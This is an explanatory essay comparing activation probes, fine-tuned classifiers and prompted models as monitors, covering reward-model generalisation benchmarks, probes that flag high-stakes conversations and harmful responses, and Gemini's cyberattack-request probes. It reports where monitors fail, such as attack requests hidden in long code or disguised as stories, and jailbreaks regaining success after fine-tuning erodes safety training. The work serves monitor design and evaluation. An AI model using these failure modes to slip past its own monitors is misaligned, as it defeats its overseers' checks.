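Clymer and colleagues trained reward models to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset, on which the model is trained, with a target dataset, on which it is tested. Some shifts change only the subject or the difficulty, for example from easy to hard programming problems. Others test for a particular mistake. In one of these, the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one at test, so length is a shortcut and every test pair is a conflict case. For the benchmark, they kept 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly.

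A model can fail on the target because it lacks the ability or because it learned the wrong rule. To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as

*S*/*T*

where *S* is the accuracy on the target after training on the source, and *T* is the accuracy that the best available method reaches when it trains on target data. Differential elicitation also subtracts a baseline:

(*S* − *Z*)/*T*

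Here *Z* is the accuracy of always choosing the response with the higher probability under the pretrained model. If *S* is 72%, *Z* is 54% and *T* is 90%, elicitation is 0.8 and differential elicitation is 0.2.

The best method was mass mean shift, a relative of the probe that subtracts one class average from the other. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on good and bad responses, and record the output of every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at the last token.
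2. Train a small classifier on each head's outputs and keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on the source data.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for bad responses from the average for good ones. This gives one direction per head.
4. For a new pair, subtract the second response's outputs from the first's, and average their cosine similarity with the 48 directions. If the result is positive, choose the first response.

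These are the results for LLaMA-30B on the 15 shifts. Matching *T* on every shift would give a score of about 48%.

| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% | 86% |
| Linear artificial tomography (subtracts averages of whole-layer activations) | 9% | 84% |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic (compares activations after "Yes" and "No") | 9% | 85% |
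| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Contrast consistent search (finds a direction without labels) | 4% | 53% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1% | 61% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% |
| Prompt tuning (trains vectors added to the prompt) | −1% | 84% |

LoRA was the most accurate method when training and test data came from the same source, so a developer who compared the methods on ordinary held-out data would have chosen it.

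### No method won everywhere

Mass mean shift had the best average, but LoRA beat it on eight of the 15 shifts. These are the differential elicitation scores for six of them:

| Training → test | LoRA | Mass mean shift | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response shorter → better response longer | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| General instructions → sycophancy | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Low-quality → high-quality responses | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
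| General instructions → requests for a wrong answer | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| General instructions → common misconceptions | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Maths → which online comment got more votes | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Random guessing can score well here because the baseline is sometimes much worse than chance. On the length shift, the baseline was almost always wrong and LoRA did no better, so LoRA must have chosen the shorter response nearly every time. Mass mean shift scored only 0.11 above guessing, so its accuracy was at most 61%. Its largest advantage over LoRA therefore came from following neither length nor the instruction reliably.

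Leaving out the length shift also reduces mass mean shift's average lead over LoRA from 6.5 percentage points to 2.5. The 6.5-point lead comes from averaging the published scores for all 15 shifts, which gives about 15% for mass mean shift and 8% for LoRA. These averages don't match the headline figures of 12% and 4%.

Mass mean shift performed close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. For instance, when the instruction called for a wrong answer, it still tended to rank the right one higher. Reading a model's representations directly didn't reliably separate following instructions from being accurate or helpful.

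### Why both results can be true

GENIES mainly compares what methods learn by default, whereas the feature-strength paper's conclusion is about how far a developer can change what they learn. Suppose a probe favors the shortcut by 1 nat and a fine-tuned model favors it by 4, so the probe has the better default. If naming the intended feature shifts the probe toward that feature by 0.1 nats and the fine-tuned model by 6, only the fine-tuned model ends up following the intended feature.

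One side experiment in GENIES did test steering. Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples greatly improved LoRA's accuracy on sycophancy, but on the length shift, LoRA kept using the shortcut even when a tenth of the examples were target examples. GENIES didn't report the same test for mass mean shift, so it doesn't show which method responds better to counterexamples.

The choice of shifts also puts LoRA at a disadvantage, because the benchmark kept those on which ordinary fine-tuning did poorly. Over the wider set of shifts that change subject, difficulty or format, LoRA and mass mean shift both averaged 0.07. On the shifts designed to test for particular mistakes, mass mean shift scored 0.14 and LoRA scored 0.09. Part of mass mean shift's advantage may therefore be real, but the benchmark probably exaggerates it.

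Model size is a poor explanation. The feature-strength study mostly used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and safety features gained strength during fine-tuning in its 27-billion-parameter model. If size were the cause, fine-tuning should have looked better in GENIES, which used a 30-billion-parameter model. Larger models in GENIES also did no better on average on the distribution shifts that test for particular mistakes.

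Naming the task in the prompt could matter more. Clymer and colleagues' fine-tuned reward model scored each response through a new, randomly initialised layer, and it could learn what the score should mean only from the training labels. They never tested LoRA with a prompt that named instruction-following, although naming the task was one of the changes that helped fine-tuning most in the feature-strength study. Some of the representation methods used such prompts, but with little sign of a benefit. Linear artificial tomography scored 4% with a prompt about how far the responder follows the instruction, compared with 9% with the prompt that mass mean shift used.

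### Accuracy and cost since 2025

Newer studies compare probes with stronger alternatives. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares how well probes, prompted models and fine-tuned models recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes and fine-tuned models trained on synthetic conversations. All three methods were tested on the same unfamiliar data, which included medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health.

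The probes used activations from Llama-3.3-70B and reached an average AUC above 0.91. They beat every 1-billion-parameter model and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and the largest prompted models beat them. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Fine-tuning was also less predictable, and its results varied considerably between runs.

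The probes needed about a millionth as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter model, which uses roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of 8,192 activations, or about 16,000 operations. This figure excludes the computation Llama-3.3-70B has already done to produce the activations.

McKenzie and colleagues removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily, but their probe still reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency". Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind used to test the probe improved it markedly, and with enough such examples it overtook the best prompted model. They didn't give the fine-tuned models the same examples, so this doesn't show that probes adapt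 better than fine-tuned models.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, made a closer comparison. They used the same collection of prompts and responses to train several probes and to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA. Each monitor then looked for harmful responses written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, took the same test. The "rolling" probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and uses the highest average. For complete responses, the researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on separate calibration data:

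| Monitor | AUC | Caught, complete response | False alarms, complete response | Caught during writing | False alarms during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 5.8% |

On complete responses, the fine-tuned model caught about as many harmful ones as the mean-pooled probe, with a third as many false alarms. It did much worse when it had to judge responses while they were still being written, where the rolling probe was more sensitive and more precise. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The probe's advantage in computation disappears if the developer has to run a separate model just to get activations for it.

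A probe can also block harmful responses from a model that has lost its safety training through further fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues used DPO to make three models refuse harmful requests, which cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate rose to 43.6%. In a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost its safety training this way, two jailbreaks succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged reduced this to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

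### Probes in production

Google uses probes in its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how simple probes failed on inputs unlike their training data, and how changing the probes' design fixed part of the problem. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, but some test prompts contained up to a million tokens of code with an attack request hidden inside.

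Averaging over that many tokens drowns out a few harmful sentences, so the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They compared their probes with prompted Gemini models. The overall error in the last column counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Legitimate security questions flagged | Overall error |
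|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 10.6% | 25.5% | 3.71% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 11.4% | 6.18% |

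Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but its overall error of 2.50% was higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The uncertainty is large enough that these differences may not be real. The cost difference is much clearer, since the selected probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper than the prompted models. Training on long prompts gave slightly better results than the new design but cost 22 times as much.

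The legitimate security questions are a kind of conflict case because they look like attacks but are harmless. One is about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit agency. The selected probe flagged fewer of these questions than Flash did, but it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned classifier, so their results support probes over a small prompted model but don't show whether probes are better than fine-tuning.

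When the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either classifier alone. McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model usually gave better results for the same amount of compute.

Another way to save computation is to ask the monitored model a question at the end of the conversation, reusing what it has already computed. With a 2,000-token conversation and a 40-token question, the model would process about 2% as many tokens as if it started again. The feature-strength researchers suggest this as an alternative to fine-tuning that may also be easier to steer than a probe. McKenzie and colleagues mention the same saving but don't know how it would affect accuracy.

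### When nobody knows the shortcut

A developer who can't name the shortcut can at least test on data from sources not used in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts this way, using 18 datasets. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that identified a prompt's source also predicted its label.

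To find the features responsible, Fomin trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and calculated a retention score for each one:

*r* = min over datasets *i* of (*w* without dataset *i*) / *w*

where *w* is the feature's weight in the probe. If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the data but only 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1, so its usefulness depends on that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing directions that identify the dataset all failed to close the gap.

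The problem extends beyond malicious prompts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rate language learners' proficiency scored 0.587 on familiar collections of texts and 0.379 on unfamiliar ones, apparently because they relied on language and topic. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries to fix a similar weakness in deception probes by limiting the probe to selected directions in the activations.

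It is unclear whether fine-tuned classifiers would do better in these tests. Fomin's probes beat ready-made guard models at detecting attacks hidden in documents or tool outputs, but those models had different training data. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes also beat larger prompted models at recognising harmful requests, but those models had no fine-tuning for the task and little prompt optimisation.

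### Choosing a method

When a developer has only confounded data, a prompted model without further training is a useful comparison because it can't learn the shortcut from that data. Probes are most attractive when computation is limited, or when the developer has examples from real use and wants to update the monitor often.

Passing uncertain cases to a larger model helps only if the probe has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. In the earlier example, the probe scored Spanish prose much lower than Spanish code, so it might pass the prose on. If **a** is still (3, 0) for language but **b** is only (0, 0.5) for code, Spanish code scores 4.6 and Spanish prose 4.4. The probe is then almost as confident about the conflict case as about its training data, so it would probably not pass that case on.

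| Situation | Method the evidence favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexamples | Fine-tuning with the intended feature named in the prompt, both in training and in use | A much stronger shortcut can still win, and ordinary test data won't reveal it |
| A few counterexamples | Fine-tuning on the original data plus counterexamples from both conflict cells, with a probe as a cheap alternative | The model may memorise the counterexamples and keep using the shortcut elsewhere |
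| A shortcut the developer can name | Editing passages from both classes so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, then training either kind of classifier | The edits may leave traces that become a new shortcut |
| An unknown shortcut | No clear winner, so compare a probe, a fine-tuned model and a prompted model on sources held out of training | All the available sources may share the same shortcut |
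| A tight computing budget | A probe on the activations of the model already in use, with uncertain cases passed to a larger model | The probe may be confidently wrong and never pass on the cases that matter |
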